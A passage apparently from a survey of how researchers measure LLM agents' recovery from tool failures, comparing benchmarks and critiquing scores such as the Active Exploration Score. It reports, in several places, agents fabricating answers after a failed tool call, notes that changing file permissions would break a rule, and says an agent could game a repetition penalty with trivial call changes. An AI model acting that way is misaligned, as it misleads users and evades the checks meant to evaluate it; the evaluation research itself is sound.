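Some of this may come from how the measures are defined. An agent that misses a corrupted result usually goes on to a different call, so one oversight can lower its noticing score and raise its replanning score. The judge also read only what the agent wrote after the result, so an agent that noticed the problem but didn't mention it would count as missing it. Among the model families, only the Qwen pair shows a clear difference on both measures. DeepSeek's reasoning model sometimes wrote its tool calls as ordinary text, which the program couldn't run.

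Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026), in *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, found that agents gave fewer made-up or wrong answers when they reasoned in writing before each action. They tested four agents with faulty files, databases and web services, both with and without this reasoning. Without it, the share of runs that ended in a made-up or wrong answer rose from 17.3% to 25.6%, while the share with a correct result barely changed (45.6% with reasoning, 45.5% without).

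The two studies are consistent with each other. Kaynar and colleagues compared the same models with and without written reasoning, whereas Kraishan compared models that had received different training. In both, recovery hardly changed while something else did, so anyone measuring only recovery would have concluded that reasoning makes no difference.

### Making more calls

In *Beyond Function Calling*, Tian, Shi and colleagues (2026) tested whether models that call tools more also get more answers right when there are faults to work around. Each of the 1,106 tasks in their benchmark, ToolBench-X, contains a fault. These include outdated documentation, arguments that get lost on the way to the tool, crashes, results in an unexpected format, and tools that contradict each other. Every task still has at least one route to the correct answer. The best of the twelve models tested, Doubao-Seed-2.0-Lite,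 solved 51.3% of the tasks.

The call expansion ratio measures the volume of calls. It is the average of C/K over all tasks, where C is the number of calls the agent made and K is the number of tools the task specifies. An agent that makes six calls on a task with four tools has a ratio of 1.5. Dividing by K prevents tasks with many tools from dominating the average.

Doubao had a ratio of 0.773, so it typically made fewer calls than there were tools. GPT-4o had a ratio of 0.948 and solved 35.9% of the tasks. Across the twelve models, the ratio correlated only weakly with accuracy (r = 0.326).

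The correlation is weak enough (r² is about 0.11) to reject the idea that call volume explains most of the differences between models, but it doesn't show that volume is irrelevant, because with twelve models the 95% confidence interval for r runs from roughly −0.31 to 0.76. A comparison between models also can't show whether a particular agent would do better if it made more calls.

Tian and colleagues found that after the first failed call, agents retried the same tool in 44% to 76% of cases, depending on the model, and stopped immediately in fewer than 12%. Both strong and weak models had high retry rates, which makes sense because retrying helps with a temporary outage but not with an outdated parameter name.

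They also sorted the failed runs by how the agent behaved. In 48.6%, the agent kept using tools intensively without solving the problem, which they call ineffective continuation. In 26.7%, it stopped early or gave an invalid answer, which they call early abandonment. In the remaining runs, the agent used too few of the tools, or used them but put together a wrong answer.

The figure of 48.6% depends partly on the cut-offs. Tian and colleagues separated heavy from light tool use at the median of each measure, which was three calls for calls after the first error and 1.00 for the expansion ratio. About half of any group lies above its median. The categories cover only failed runs. If successful agents persisted just as often, persistence wouldn't distinguish success from failure, and telling agents to give up sooner could make them worse.

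A further experiment gives better evidence about the cause. On 200 tasks, five models lost 35 to 50 points of accuracy when the tools were faulty. Tian and colleagues gave the agents a second chance on the tasks they had failed. Ten more rounds of interaction raised accuracy by 3.5 to 11.5 points, whereas a short hint about what was wrong with the tools raised it by 25.5 to 35.5 points. With the hint, GPT-5.4 Mini reached 84%, against 52% with the extra rounds. So the agents could usually carry out a recovery once they knew what the fault was. (Both second chances went only to runs already known to have failed, so these accuracies are higher than an agent could expect in ordinary use.)

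### How the error reaches the model

A tool's error message reaches the model only through the surrounding software, which may leave the message in the tool's result, add advice to it, move it to another part of the conversation, or delete the failed call. In *Same Error, Different Recovery*, Woo, Conde and Reviriego (2026) tested whether these choices change what the model does next.

The study varied where the error appeared, whether a sentence of guidance came with it, whether the failed call stayed in the conversation, and whether the message opened a new user turn. It tested thirteen open-weight models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The engine always produced the same output for the same input, so random variation can't explain the differences between conditions.

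Their first study used three kinds of error. The correct action was to repeat the call after a temporary error, call again with the corrected value after a fixable error, and stop and tell the user after a permanent error. For the "note" columns below, the software deleted the failed call and described the error in a note after the user's request. The figures are the share of correct next actions.

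| Model and error | Error in tool result | Tool result + guidance | Note | Note + guidance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, temporary | 0% | 8% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, fixable | 2% | 100% | 95% | 100% |
| Qwen3-8B, permanent | 100% | 100% | 60% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, temporary | 98% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, fixable | 98% | 93% | 92% | 100% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, permanent | 2% | 10% | 0% | 0% |

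In the ordinary form (first column), Qwen almost always stopped and Llama almost always called again, whatever the error, so neither model was using the error to decide whether to continue. Llama would look far better at recovery on a test with only temporary errors, and Qwen would have an equally large advantage on one with only permanent errors. For fixable errors, one sentence of guidance reversed the ranking, raising Qwen from 2% to 100% and lowering Llama from 98% to 93%.

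However, the guidance gives the correct action. For a temporary error, it reads, "Retrying the same call is expected to succeed." The columns with guidance therefore measure whether a model follows advice, not whether it can diagnose the error itself.

Deleting the failed call hurt the Llama models most. Llama-3.3-70B stopped after 95% of permanent errors in the ordinary form, but after only 2% when the note replaced the failed call. It stopped every time when the software kept the failed call and put the same note in a new user turn. This last form did best on average, but not for every model.

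Woo and colleagues then built the guidance into their inference engine, the program that runs the model and converts its output into tool calls. They tested it on ToolMaze, a benchmark for recovery introduced in *When Tools Fail* (Zhu, Ma and colleagues, 2026). Success on explicit errors rose by 14.2 points for models with 7 to 8 billion parameters and by 10.5 points for larger ones. Part of the gain comes from ToolMaze's scoring, because a run with a temporary fault passes only if the model calls the failed tool at least twice, as the guidance recommends. The same change had no measurable effect on Kraishan's tasks. Those tasks are scored on the final state after several user turns, which one better decision may not change.

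The choice of engine mattered more than the form of the message. Llama-3.3-70B passed 82% of fault-free ToolMaze runs in Woo and colleagues' engine and 24% in llama.cpp, a widely used alternative. On Kraishan's tasks, llama.cpp couldn't read many of the tool calls written by Llama-3.1-8B, and two other engines, vLLM and SGLang, rejected conversations in which the model had made several calls in one turn. A run that stopped for this reason scored zero.

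The prompt also affects how well agents recover. When Zhu and colleagues warned Claude Sonnet 4.6 that tools might fail and outlined ways to recover, its success rate with explicit, temporary faults rose from 49% to 75.5%, close to its 77% success rate without faults.

When two agents run in different frameworks, the frameworks may cause a difference in their recovery rates. A fair comparison of models needs the same prompt, the same error text in the same place, and the same rules for keeping failed calls. Where that isn't possible, evaluators can run each agent without faults in its own framework and count separately the calls that the software failed to read. A difference caused by the framework shouldn't be credited to the model, but it still matters to someone choosing a complete product, because the framework is part of that product.

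### When recovery is evidence of robustness

Recovery also depends on what the environment allows. In the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, agents reached the correct result in 60% of runs with a timeout and 6.6% of runs in which the system denied permission to read a file. The test normally prevented agents from changing file permissions. When the researchers lifted that restriction, DeepSeek-V4's success on the denied files rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B only went from 0% to 4.2%. The restriction had hidden a large difference in ability. (On a real system, someone may have denied access on purpose, and an agent that changes the permissions would be breaking a rule rather than recovering.)

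When retrying could not clear a fault, agents that repeated the failing call at most once were correct 45.1% of the time, compared with 10.9% for those that repeated it three or more times. This doesn't show that retrying is harmful when it could clear the fault.

ToolMaze varies the fault and the number of alternative routes. Zhu and colleagues count an agent as having recovered if it carries out a valid response, even if it doesn't go on to complete the task. A valid response may be a retry, a switch to another route or a justified stop. An agent that switches to the right tool but later makes an unrelated mistake has recovered by this definition but not by Kraishan's. ToolMaze scores wasted calls separately, as a recovery cost.

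When the prompt included the warning, models recovered from 81% of explicit faults that cleared on a retry and 38% of those that were permanent. Recovery was best in tasks where the broken tool had a direct substitute, and worse where there was no alternative or the agent had to navigate several interacting routes.

Chen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) point out in *BENCH2ROBUST* that when faults are random, an agent's results depend on luck as well as on the quality of its decisions. An agent that retries everything looks robust if the faults happen to clear, and an agent that makes a reasonable choice can still fail if they don't. Their framework therefore sets in advance whether the original route still works, the agent must switch to another, or no route remains.

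They also tested the same four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with and without alternative tools. On 402 retail tasks with faults, it passed 20.1% with the standard tools and 31.9% with alternatives added. The gain was much smaller on the full set of 1,339 tasks, from 23.2% to 26.4%, so the size of the benefit depends on the tasks.

A model's baseline ability can also distort the comparison. On Chen and colleagues' telecom tasks, the same small Qwen model passed 21.1% without faults and 19.3% with them, while GLM-4.7, a much stronger model, fell from 89.5% to 68.4%. Qwen lost fewer points and kept a larger share of its original score, but mainly because it solved few tasks to begin with. GLM still solved more than three times as many tasks with faulty tools, and most users would prefer it.

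An agent that succeeds more often without faults doesn't necessarily recover better from them. On the 402 retail tasks, the four-billion-parameter Qwen scored higher than the eight-billion-parameter version without faults (64.3% to 58.3%) but lower with them (20.1% to 33.3%). Zhu and colleagues estimate from six open-weight models that a tenfold increase in size is associated with 17.9 more points of fault-free success but only 4.9 more points of recovery. The estimate is rough, since it rests on six models from different developers, but it is a reason to measure recovery directly rather than infer it from fault-free success.

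Finally, small differences may be noise. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, ran coding agents repeatedly on the same tasks and found that the success rate of a single run varied by 2.2 to 6 points, depending on which run they picked. The variation remained at temperature 0, which is meant to make a model always choose its most likely next word. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), their calculations imply that detecting a 2-point improvement takes about 9 runs, and a 1-point improvement about 36. Halving the difference quadruples the runs needed because random error shrinks with the square root of the number of runs.

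Some agents are much more consistent. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra attempted 50 computer-use tasks five times each. It got full marks every time on 42 tasks and never got full marks on six, so only two tasks had mixed results. The number of runs a recovery test needs therefore depends on the model and the tasks, and evaluators can estimate it by first running the tasks several times without faults.

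## How penalties for repeated failures change a score

Lv and colleagues introduced the Active Exploration Score (AES) to measure how readily an agent abandons a tool that has stopped working. After a call fails, the score penalises every failed repeat, whether the agent is stuck or waiting out a brief outage.

### The formula and its values

AES is calculated as e^(−(n_old − 1)), where e is about 2.718 and n_old counts "repeated invalid attempts". This count has to include the first failure, because Lv and colleagues say that a score of 1.0 stands for immediate adaptation, and the formula gives 1.0 only when n_old is 1. By itself, the quoted phrase could mean only the repeats.

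| Invalid attempts | AES | Loss from the latest attempt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | – |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.63 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.23 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

Each further attempt multiplies the score by 0.37, so the first repeat lowers the score more than all later ones combined. An agent that gives up on a tool after five attempts scores less than 0.02 higher than one that tries fifty times.

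If the agent never makes an invalid attempt, n_old is 0 and the formula gives a score of 2.72, well above the supposed maximum. This can easily happen. In one printed run, the user asks for a place's district, and the RL agent goes straight to the district lookup without calling the broken coordinates tool.

The other case is an agent that fails once and then makes up an answer. In another printed run, the SFT agent calls the distance tool, reads that the tool is not available, and replies that it has calculated a distance of 10,343.2 metres. It made one invalid attempt, so by the formula it would score a perfect 1. (Lv and colleagues don't report AES for that test, in which no spare tool existed, but an agent could do the same when there is one.)

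The result also depends on whether the evaluator scores each run and averages the scores, or averages the number of attempts and applies the formula once. If one run has one attempt and another has three, their scores average 0.57, but applying the formula to the average of two attempts gives 0.37. Because each additional attempt lowers the score by less than the one before, the first method never gives a lower result than the second.

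### What the published averages imply

Lv and colleagues report AES for ten versions of their agent: the untrained model, four stages of SFT and five of RL. They ran three tests. In the error test, a tool returns the message "This tool is unavailable now", and a spare tool can do the same job. In the tool-redirection test, the message names the spare. In the value-redirection test, it gives a new verification code to use with the same tool.

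This makes 30 averages for the distance tool, eight of which are exactly 0 or 1. Of the other 22, 20 are multiples of 1/320 when rounded to the four decimal places given. For example, 0.0063 is 2/320 and 0.4375 is 140/320. Only about 3% of four-decimal numbers would fit by chance. The simplest explanation is that 320 of the 880 test tasks need the distance tool, and that nearly every run on them scored exactly 0 or exactly 1.

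The exceptions support this reading. After 80 steps of RL, the agent averaged 0.4699 in the error test, which is 150.37/320. A mix of 150 runs scoring 1, one run with two attempts scoring 0.37, and 169 runs scoring 0 would give this average. For the coordinates tool, the error and tool-redirection averages fit a total of 270 tasks. When the total score is not a whole number, its fractional part is 0.37 or 0.74, which matches one or two runs with two attempts.

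The formula can't produce a zero, only a number that rounds to 0.0000 after many invalid attempts. After 200 steps of SFT, the agent's average score for the distance tool under value redirection was 0.0000. To get below 0.00005, it would have needed an average of at least 10.9 invalid attempts per task, since ln(20,000) is 9.9. That is about 3,490 calls over 320 tasks. But its average chain length in that test was 2.16, so it made only about 1,900 calls across all 880 tasks.

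A printed run from the final SFT agent gives similar evidence. The agent calls the distance tool with code 2, reads that the code is now 3, and then looks up the name belonging to a phone number. Under the formula, this one invalid attempt scores 1, which alone would raise the average to 0.0031. The reported average for that agent is also 0.0000. The formula could produce that average only if the agent later repeated the old call at least five more times.

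The averages imply that the scoring gives zero to runs in which the agent never adapts, a rule the paper doesn't state. The scoring code would show whether this is right. The same total of 320 fits all ten versions of the agent, so runs that never reached the broken tool probably stay in the average too, with a score of 0 or 1 instead of 2.72.

Under that rule, an agent that invents an answer after one failure no longer gets full marks. The rule also changes what a score means. After 40 steps of RL, the agent's AES in the error test was 0.3375. It seems to have adapted immediately in about a third of the runs and never in the rest, but the formula would give a similar score to an agent that typically repeats a failed call once.

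The exponential penalty therefore barely affects these results. Replacing it with the much gentler 1/n would raise the average from 0.4699 to 0.4703. For the distance tool, AES is effectively the share of runs in which the agent changed its approach after a single failure.

### Adapting without getting the answer right

| Distance tool | Untrained: AES | Untrained: accuracy | SFT: AES | SFT: accuracy | RL: AES | RL: accuracy |
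|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | 0.33 | 20.7% | 0.01 | 58.8% | 0.44 | 72.7% |
| Tool redirection | 0.99 | 23.5% | 0.12 | 58.1% | 0.99 | 88.9% |
| Value redirection | 0.95 | 30.5% | 0.00 | 58.2% | 1.00 | 68.5% |

The SFT and RL columns are for the fully trained agents. Accuracy covers all 880 tasks, so the SFT agent can get 58% right while hardly ever adapting. If 320 of those tasks need the distance tool, an agent that solved only the other 560 would reach 63.6%.

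Lv and colleagues emphasise that AES stays close to 1 under redirection with RL but collapses with SFT. However, the untrained model also scores 0.99 for the distance tool and 1.00 for the coordinates tool under tool redirection, with an accuracy of about 23% in both cases. It follows the instruction to use another tool but usually still gets the task wrong. So RL seems mostly to have preserved a flexibility that Qwen already had, and SFT to have removed it.

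In the error test, where the error message doesn't say what to do instead, the untrained model beats the final RL agent on two of the three tools. Its AES is 0.80 against 0.52 for the coordinates tool, and 0.58 against 0.15 for the adult-ticket tool. RL training made the agent less likely to stop calling the ticket tool, and its AES for that tool fell from 0.38 after 80 steps to 0.15 at the end. Accuracy in the same test rose from 44.8% to 54.3%, probably because the agent improved on the tasks that don't need ticket prices.

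The last row of the table raises the most doubt about AES as a measure of adaptability. The RL agent had a perfect AES under value redirection, so it apparently used the new code immediately in every run. Yet it gave about 200 fewer correct answers than in the unchanged sandbox, and its accuracy was lower than in the error test, where its AES was only 0.44. Switching to the new code quickly was evidently not enough to finish the task.

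SFT's low scores probably come from its training examples, all of which were successful runs. Lv and colleagues tested this by adding examples in which a tool returns an unexpected message and the agent corrects its next call. With these added, the final SFT agent lost 3.2 points of accuracy under tool redirection, compared with 45.3 without them. (The appendix gives smaller losses for the original SFT agent, from 17 to 33 points depending on the tool, but even the smallest is far above 3.2.)

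### When repeating a call is right

Whether an agent should repeat a call depends first on whether the fault is temporary. In ToolMaze, Zhu and colleagues give temporary faults standard web codes such as 503 (service temporarily unavailable), 504 (gateway timeout) and 429 (too many requests). Each temporary fault affects only the first call, so one retry clears it. Permanent faults have codes such as 404 (tool not found), 410 (permanently removed) and 402 (quota exhausted), and retrying does not help.

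The message in the OpenAgent error test, "This tool is unavailable now", sounds more like the first kind. An agent could reasonably try the tool once more before switching to the spare. If the second call also fails, the agent's AES is 0.37.

The score is unclear when an agent repeats a failed call unchanged and the second call succeeds. Chen and colleagues describe a customer-service agent that asks for a user's details, gets a "Too Many Requests" error, immediately repeats the call and receives the details. It then completes all three of the user's requests. The formula gives this agent 1 because it made one invalid attempt, but the unstated rule may give it 0 because it never changed its call. This ambiguity doesn't arise in Lv and colleagues' tests if the broken tool stays broken.

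When the agent can't tell which kind of fault it has met, each failure makes another retry less likely to work. Suppose, as an invented example, that half of all faults are permanent and a temporary one has a 50% chance of clearing at each retry. The first retry then works 25% of the time. If it fails, the fault is more likely to be permanent, so the second retry works only 17% of the time. If the failures continue, the third works 10% of the time and the fourth 6%. A penalty based on these odds would be light for the first repeat and heavier for later ones. AES does the reverse, taking off 0.63 for the first repeat and 0.09 for the third.

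Some faults require the agent to correct its call before retrying. Under value redirection, the agent has to call the same tool with the new code, so n_old can't count every call to that tool. It presumably counts only calls with the old code. This doesn't settle how to score an agent that tries a different wrong code, which neither repeats the failed call nor succeeds.

The harm from repeating a failed call also depends on what the call does. Repeating a lookup that timed out is harmless, but repeating a booking that timed out after the service recorded it may produce two bookings. Chen and colleagues exclude this possibility from their simulation, where a call that returns an error is never carried out, which they describe as a simplification. On a live system, one repeat of a payment could matter more than ten repeats of a search, but the searches would score worse under a plain count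 of repeats.

An agent may also need to repeat a call after a silent failure. Some of ToolMaze's temporary faults return a plausible-looking result with a flaw such as a missing field or an impossible value, and repeating the call gives the correct result. Agents seldom repeat it. Even when the prompt warned them about faults, they recovered from only about 28% of these silent faults, compared with 81% of temporary faults with an error message. A penalty on identical calls would discourage the repeat they need. AES would miss these failures if the evaluator counted only calls that return an error as invalid.

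### Recovery rate and recovery cost

Zhu and colleagues know in advance whether a retry will work, so they can avoid penalising a sensible one. Their recovery rate covers only runs in which the agent encountered the fault, and it counts a retry after a temporary fault as a recovery. The rate doesn't reflect how long the agent took, so they also calculate a recovery cost.

Let c be the number of calls the agent made from the first faulty result to the end of the task, and c* the smallest number that would have been enough, including any necessary retries. The penalty is 1 − c*/c if the agent completes the task and 1 if it doesn't.

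Suppose an agent repeats a failed call once and so makes five calls when four would have been enough. Its recovery cost is 0.2. If it makes eleven calls when ten would have been enough, its recovery cost is 0.09. AES would be 0.37 in both cases. Recovery cost therefore penalizes a wasted call less when a lot of work was left, which is reasonable if the evaluator cares about the total number of calls but less so if each failed call does damage.

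In practice, the average recovery cost is close to the failure rate, because a failed run adds 1 to the total and a wasted call usually adds much less. The figures below are for temporary faults with an error message.

| Model and prompt | Tasks failed | Recovery cost |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.7, standard | 63.5% | 56.6% |
| MiniMax-M2.7, with warning | 55.8% | 50.4% |
| GLM-5.1, standard | 40.0% | 37.9% |
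| GLM-5.1, with warning | 33.8% | 32.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, standard | 51.0% | 49.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, with warning | 24.5% | 23.2% |

The warning more than halved both Claude's recovery cost and the number of failed tasks. The drop in failed tasks could account for nearly all of the drop in recovery cost, so the lower recovery cost may not mean that Claude had learned to recover with fewer calls.

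The recovery cost is lower than the failure rate in every row, even though wasted calls can only increase the cost. This is because Zhu and colleagues average over all runs and assign zero cost to runs in which the agent never encountered the fault. An agent that fails the task because it went wrong before reaching the broken tool therefore has a recovery cost of zero. Measuring how many calls agents waste would require averaging only over runs in which the agent encountered the fault and still completed the task.

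### Measuring loops failure by failure

In *SciAgentGym*, Shen, Yang and colleagues (2026) looked at what agents do immediately after each failed call. They gave a range of models 259 tasks from physics, chemistry, materials science and the life sciences, with tools for jobs such as computing the shape of a molecule. The runs contained 6,617 errors.

| Measure | Definition | Median across models |
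|---|---|---|
| Adaptation | Share of failures after which the agent's next action is different | 32.9% |
| Tuning | Share of changed calls to the same tool that succeed | 6.6% |
| Switching | Share of moves to another tool or approach that succeed | 15.3% |
| Loop escape | 1 − the share of failures followed by an identical call that also fails | 35.7% |

Loop escape penalises an identical retry only if it fails again, so an agent isn't penalised for getting past a brief outage by repeating its call. Adaptation penalises identical retries even when they work. For any one model, the difference between the two scores is therefore the share of failures that an identical retry fixed. The medians differ by 2.8 points, which suggests that only about 4% of identical retries worked (2.8 out of 67.1), although subtracting the medians of two measures isn't strictly valid.

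That makes sense in this environment because the tools run locally with fixed random seeds, so a call with a missing parameter will fail the same way every time. In one run, an agent left out a parameter when asking for a molecule's three-dimensional properties, read the error, and called the same tool again with the parameter filled in. This is a successful tuning, and most of these failures would have needed the same kind of correction.

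The tuning and switching scores measure how often an agent succeeds when it tries something new, but don't show how often it tries. An agent that switches tools after only one of a hundred failures, and succeeds that time, has a switching score of 100%. Someone comparing two agents also needs their adaptation scores.

Loop escape gives every failure the same weight, so the low figure doesn't mean that agents got stuck in two thirds of their runs. For example, an agent might fail once and move on in nine of ten runs, but make the same failing call 20 times in the other. Of the 29 failures, 19 are followed by an identical failure, so loop escape is only 34%. AES, which gives every run the same weight, would be 0.90. Shen and colleagues allowed up to 50 rounds of tool use per attempt, enough for a few stuck runs to dominate a model's score.

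This may partly explain why identical repeats look so much more common here than in Kraishan's tests, where agents made the same call three times in a row in fewer than 2% of trials. Kraishan also counted trials instead of failures and stopped each run after 15 calls.

Shen and colleagues also tracked recovery, defined as a correct action immediately after a mistake, over the course of a run. Qwen3-VL-8B's recovery rate fell from 29% early on to 10% and stayed low. Claude Sonnet 4's rose from 40% at steps 2–3 to 57% at steps 6–7, fell to 9% at steps 8–9, then rose to 63% at steps 10–12. The researchers interpret this as a difficult middle phase that strong models can get through. The pattern could also reflect which runs are left, since easy tasks end early and only longer runs reach the later steps. A two-step window may also contain few mistakes, so a single stuck run could account for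 much of the dip.

As in the OpenAgent study, training on examples of error recovery helped. An eight-billion-parameter Qwen model solved 30.1% of the tasks when trained on runs that included errors and their corrections, compared with 26.6% when trained only on error-free runs.

### Steep, gradual and stepped penalties

Chen and colleagues built penalties into the reward they used to train an agent. If the agent completes the task, the reward is 1, reduced by a length discount and a repetition penalty. If it doesn't, the reward is 0.3 times the share of required actions it carried out, again reduced for repetition.

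The length discount subtracts 0.02 for each turn after the 12th, with a floor of 0.3. The repetition penalty is more abrupt. Two identical calls don't change the reward, a third halves it, and a fourth reduces it to zero.

The next table compares three ways of scoring the same behaviour. The agent makes the same failing call one to five times, then switches to a spare tool and completes the task without further mistakes. After the first failure, four calls are enough to complete the task. The third column shows 1 minus the recovery cost, so that higher scores are better throughout.

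| Failed attempts | AES | 1 − recovery cost | Chen and colleagues' repetition factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.37 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.14 | 0.67 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 0.05 | 0.57 | 0 |
| 5 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0 |

A steep penalty such as AES rewards agents for leaving a tool at the first error. This suits a test in which a failed tool never recovers and a substitute is always available, which is roughly what Lv and colleagues built. If outages were brief, AES would favour agents that abandon good tools too soon. One advantage of AES over TER is that a single stuck run lowers the average no more than any other run that scores zero.

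A gradual penalty rewards finishing the task. Two or three retries lower the score only slightly if they lead to an answer, so an agent has no reason to give up on a tool that might start working again. But an agent can also make many pointless calls and still score well. Chen and colleagues allowed at most 25 steps per task, so if each step counts as a turn, the discount never subtracts more than 0.26 and the floor of 0.3 never applies.

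The stepped penalty allows a fixed number of attempts, and its effect depends on whether that number is enough to get past the faults. In Chen and colleagues' simulation, a tool that isn't blocked can have at most two random faults in a row, so a third call always gets through. An agent that persists after two faults is right to do so, but it loses half its reward for making three identical calls. Each call has a 26% chance of returning an error message, so about 7% of calls (0.26²) would need a third attempt, ignoring the limit of five random faults per task.

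The last step is harsher still, giving a score of 0 to an agent that completes the task after four identical calls. An agent that fails the task after carrying out a third of the required actions, without repeating itself, scores 0.1, although a user would nearly always prefer the first agent.

A penalty used in training also has to leave the model something to learn from. Chen and colleagues' method compares 16 attempts at the same task and ignores the group if the rewards are almost identical. If all 16 attempts contain four identical calls, every reward is zero and the model learns nothing from them. The penalty couldn't prevent loops by itself, and this may be why. When the researchers removed a separate constraint keeping the model close to its starting point, training collapsed within 25 to 30 iterations, with a repetition rate above 80%. An agent could also avoid the penalty by making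 a trivial change to each call, since only identical calls count.

None of these penalties rewards an agent for recognising that nothing will work. Chen and colleagues included tasks in which every route was blocked, but only in training, and the reward had no term for stopping correctly. They worried that such a term would teach the agent to give up too early. The untrained model did this in one of their examples. After a garbled response to its first lookup, it handed the customer over to a human after two calls, although it could have looked the customer up by email. On the same task, the trained model met an error about an unknown field, switched to another tool for finding orders, and completed the exchange. Each model made only one failed call before changing its approach, so a score based on repeats alone would rate them the same.

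Evaluators can avoid much of this difficulty by publishing the counts behind the score: how many runs had one failed attempt, how many had two, how many of the repeats were identical, and how many runs ended without any change of approach. In the error test for the distance tool, the final RL agent's AES of 0.4375 implies that 140 runs adapted after one failure and 180 never adapted. These counts are easier to interpret than the score, and anyone who prefers a different penalty can apply it to them.

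## Exploration as the search for new information

The Active Exploration Score (AES) treats exploration as a change of approach after a failed call. In most AI research, exploration means looking for new information, and exploitation means using the information an agent already has. An agent can explore in this sense when no call has failed, and it can switch tools after a failure without learning anything useful.

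### Three meanings of exploration

Suppose a user wants the cheapest courier for a parcel, and the agent has a price tool for each of eight couriers. Researchers might call any of these exploration:

- Switching after a failure: one courier's tool returns an error, and the agent tries another courier.
- Covering more of an unknown space: the agent gets prices from six couriers instead of two.
- Gathering information that improves a later decision: the agent gets a price that leads it to a cheaper choice.

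An agent that checks six expensive couriers covers three times as much as one that checks two cheap ones, but its user pays more.

*Look Before You Leap* (2026) has agents explore simulated environments before they have any task, and measures the coverage and usefulness of that exploration separately. Coverage is the share of preset checkpoints, such as key objects and locations, that an agent reaches. To measure usefulness, the researchers compare how often Qwen3-4B succeeds at tasks with and without the exploration beforehand. They use the same model throughout so that any difference comes from the exploration. Poor exploration sometimes lowered later success.

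Training can also reduce coverage. Qwen3-4B's coverage fell from 28.5% to 18.8% after reinforcement learning on tasks with the GRPO algorithm. Lv and colleagues also trained their RL agent with GRPO, and it was less likely than the untrained model to change its approach when the coordinates or ticket tool broke. Rewarding an agent only for finishing tasks may discourage it from exploring.

### Scoring exploration as if exploitation were perfect

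An agent can fail because it never found the information it needed, or because it found the information and used it badly. *Disentangling Exploration of Large Language Models by Optimal Exploitation* (Grams, Betz and colleagues, 2025) separates these two causes by calculating what a perfect decision-maker could have achieved with the information the agent had.

Their agents move through mazes and grids of rooms, collecting balls worth different amounts, for several episodes on the same map. After each episode, a program works out the best return anyone could get using only what the agent has seen. The program makes no mistakes in using information, so only missing information can keep its return below the maximum. This gives two gaps:

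- Exploration gap = best possible return − best return from what the agent has seen
- Exploitation gap = best return from what the agent has seen − the agent's actual return

The two gaps add up to the agent's regret, which is the total return it missed. Grams and colleagues illustrate this with a small example in which the best possible return is 15.

| Episode | Agent's return | Best return from what it has seen | Exploration gap | Exploitation gap | Regret |
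|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 9 | 9 | 6 | 0 | 6 |
| Next | 3 | 12 | 3 | 9 | 12 |

In the next episode, the agent tries an unfamiliar route and collects much less. Its regret doubles, but its exploration gap halves because it now knows how to get 12. Someone who looked only at returns would conclude that the agent had got worse. The exploitation gap of 9 comes from finding out about the new route, so it isn't a mistake here.

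The method needs a program that can calculate the best plan. That is feasible on a small map where an agent may collect at most three balls, but not for an agent that books travel through live services. *Should You Use Your Large Language Model to Explore or Exploit?* (Harris and Slivkins, 2026) instead separates exploration from exploitation by giving models tasks that need only one of them. Reasoning models were the most promising at exploitation in these tests, though they were often too slow or expensive for practical use.

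### Finding wasted moves without knowing the best plan

In *Exploration and Exploitation Errors Are Measurable for Language Model Agents*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) look for moves that no reasonable strategy would include, so they can score an agent without choosing a correct route for it.

The agent moves one cell at a time on a grid and learns what a cell contains only by entering it. Some cells hold tasks, and the agent may have to complete certain tasks before others. It wins by completing the goal task. The tasks have random names such as "D7UX", so the agent can't guess their order from general knowledge.

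Two definitions determine what the agent should be doing:

- A pending task is one that the agent has found and is now able to complete, but hasn't completed.
- An unobserved cell is an open cell next to one the agent has visited, which it hasn't entered itself.

Completing a pending task is exploitation, and entering an unobserved cell is exploration. At each step, the agent is in one of four situations.

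| Situation | Useful destinations | A wasted move counts as |
|---|---|---|
| No pending tasks | Unobserved cells | An exploration error |
| The goal is pending | The goal | An exploitation error |
| Only other tasks are pending, and no unobserved cells remain | Pending tasks | An exploitation error |
| Only other tasks are pending, and unobserved cells remain | Pending tasks and unobserved cells | Both kinds of error |

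A move is wasted if it neither reaches a useful destination nor brings the agent closer to one. When there are several destinations, this test is too weak, because an agent can walk in circles and always be getting closer to one of them. Park and colleagues therefore also examine the no-progress stretch, which is the agent's path since it last completed a pending task or entered an unobserved cell. They give this stretch a stale score, S = c + e + n, where:

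- c is the number of independent loops in the path. It equals the number of different connections the agent has used between cells, minus the number of different cells, plus 1.
- e counts every use of a connection beyond the second.
- n counts every visit to a cell beyond the second.

A move that raises the stale score is an error even if it brings the agent closer to a destination.

For example, suppose cells A, B, C and D form a square. The agent has already visited all four, and it now walks round the square, starting at A. Unobserved cells lie on every side, so each move brings the agent closer to one.

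| Move | c | e | n | Stale score | Error? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3: A to B to C to D | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| 4: D to A | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 5–7: A to B to C to D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | No |
| 8: D to A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | Yes |
| 9: A to B | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | Yes |

The fourth move closes the loop, which now has four connections and four cells (4 − 4 + 1 = 1). The eighth move brings the agent to A for the third time, counting the start. The agent learns nothing new from the first eight moves, but only two of them count as errors. Every move from the eighth onward is an error.

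The allowance of two comes from research on exploring unknown networks, where an efficient explorer may need to use each connection twice, once in each direction. An agent on a grid has to walk back out of a dead end, but an agent that calls tools doesn't need to backtrack because its earlier results stay in its input. The same allowance would therefore be too generous for repeated lookups.

### Why exploration errors predicted success so well

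Park and colleagues calculate an exploration error rate by dividing the number of exploration errors by the number of steps at which exploring was useful. They calculate an exploitation error rate in the same way. Across 13 models, the logarithm of the exploration error rate explained almost all the variation in success rate (R² = 0.947), while the logarithm of the exploitation error rate explained almost none (R² = 0.006).

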